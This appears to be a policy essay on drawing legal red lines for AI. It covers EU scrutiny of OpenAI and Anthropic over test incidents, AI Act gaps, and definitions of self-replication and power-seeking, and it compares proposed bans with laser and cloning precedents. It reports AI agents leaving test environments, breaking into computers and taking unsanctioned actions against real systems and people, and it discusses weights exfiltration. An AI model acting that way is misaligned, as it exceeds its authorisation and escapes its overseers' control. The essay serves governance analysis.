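According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said publicly only that it was assessing the replies.

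OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

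The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Its drafters presumably meant trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and do not seem to have considered an agent that leaves by itself. British law had a similar gap because its drafters had not imagined that scientists would make embryos without fertilisation. The gap in the AI Act could matter more over time if companies and governments keep more of their most capable research models for internal use, as 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected.

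Even if the Act applies, Article 5 does not forbid an AI system to break into computers. The Commission would have to argue that the companies did not assess or reduce risks properly, which is a standard rather than a bright line. California argued similarly when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Although the system clearly crossed a line, the legal argument is about how careful the developer was.

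Legislators could avoid that argument and draw a bright line by making developers strictly liable for break-ins by their models. But companies might then run fewer demanding tests or report problems more slowly. Government testers would face the same difficulty. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people in ten of its own evaluation runs. Legislators could exempt anyone who reports an incident promptly, but they would have to define "promptly" and decide how much damage to excuse.

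### How defenders would narrow the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, accepts that many red lines begin with a grey area. It recommends marking where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and where it is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the gap. For self-replication, a nightly backup would be acceptable, while an agent sending its weights to an outside server would be unacceptable. Regulators could then decide the cases in between, such as whether an agent may start 50 helpers without asking.

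According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", since an AI might gather computing power or information merely to do what its user wanted. One suggested definition of power-seeking is an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition would probably include an assistant buying a faster computer on its user's instructions, so the definition would need a list of exceptions.

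This method resembles how courts develop the law, and it could work well for self-replication. It is less promising for automated research, where most of laboratories' daily work falls among the unclear cases. It is also slow, so the cases may be out of date before regulators settle them.

Under the essay's proposal, once regulators have set a red line, developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross it. The essay acknowledges that developers of current language models "probably" cannot do so, and says they should then start again with a new design. This is consistent, but it means that a red line against self-replication, which sounds like a ban on a rare and alarming event, could forbid nearly every advanced chatbot until somebody invents a different kind of AI. People who think the danger is great may accept that, as Tegmark does with his approval system, but many governments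 that would support "no self-replication" as a slogan would not.

### The lines closest to lasers and cloning

The precedents suggest looking for a line around something that few people want and that outsiders can recognise. Some proposals come close.

| Proposed line | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Blinding lasers | Outsiders cannot inspect command systems |
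| No sexual images of children made with AI | Reproductive cloning | Downloadable models can make them in private |
| No AI sending its own weights elsewhere without permission | Implanting a cloned embryo | Does not restrain openly released models |
| No AI breaking into computers | The birth of a cloned baby | Visible only after the harm |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Biological weapons treaty | Depends on what the user already knows |
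| No automated AI research | None | No agreed starting point, and great demand |

The line around nuclear launches most resembles the laser ban. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither has much to gain from handing those decisions to a machine. But the agreement leaves some cases unclear. If an AI warning system showed that missiles would land in six minutes and recommended a response, the president would formally decide but might have no time to question the recommendation.

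Generating sexual images of children is the AI capability most like human cloning, because almost everyone condemns it and an investigator can usually recognise the images without asking what the model was designed for. Many countries' criminal laws already cover such images. However, making one takes only a computer and a downloaded model, whereas cloning a baby would take a clinic, many eggs and many women. A clear definition helps police prosecute people but does much less to stop them from making the images.

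A model's weights leaving its developer's computers is more like a cloned embryo entering a womb. Each is a discrete event that a law can forbid before the worst harm occurs. A developer can also guard against the loss of weights by limiting how much data may leave its servers, without having to know the model's goals. The departure of weights is probably the best behavioural line that governments could write down soon, though it would apply only to models whose developers keep the weights secret.

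The first four lines could all be worth having, but none limits how capable an AI may become, so a company could obey all four and still build a superintelligence.
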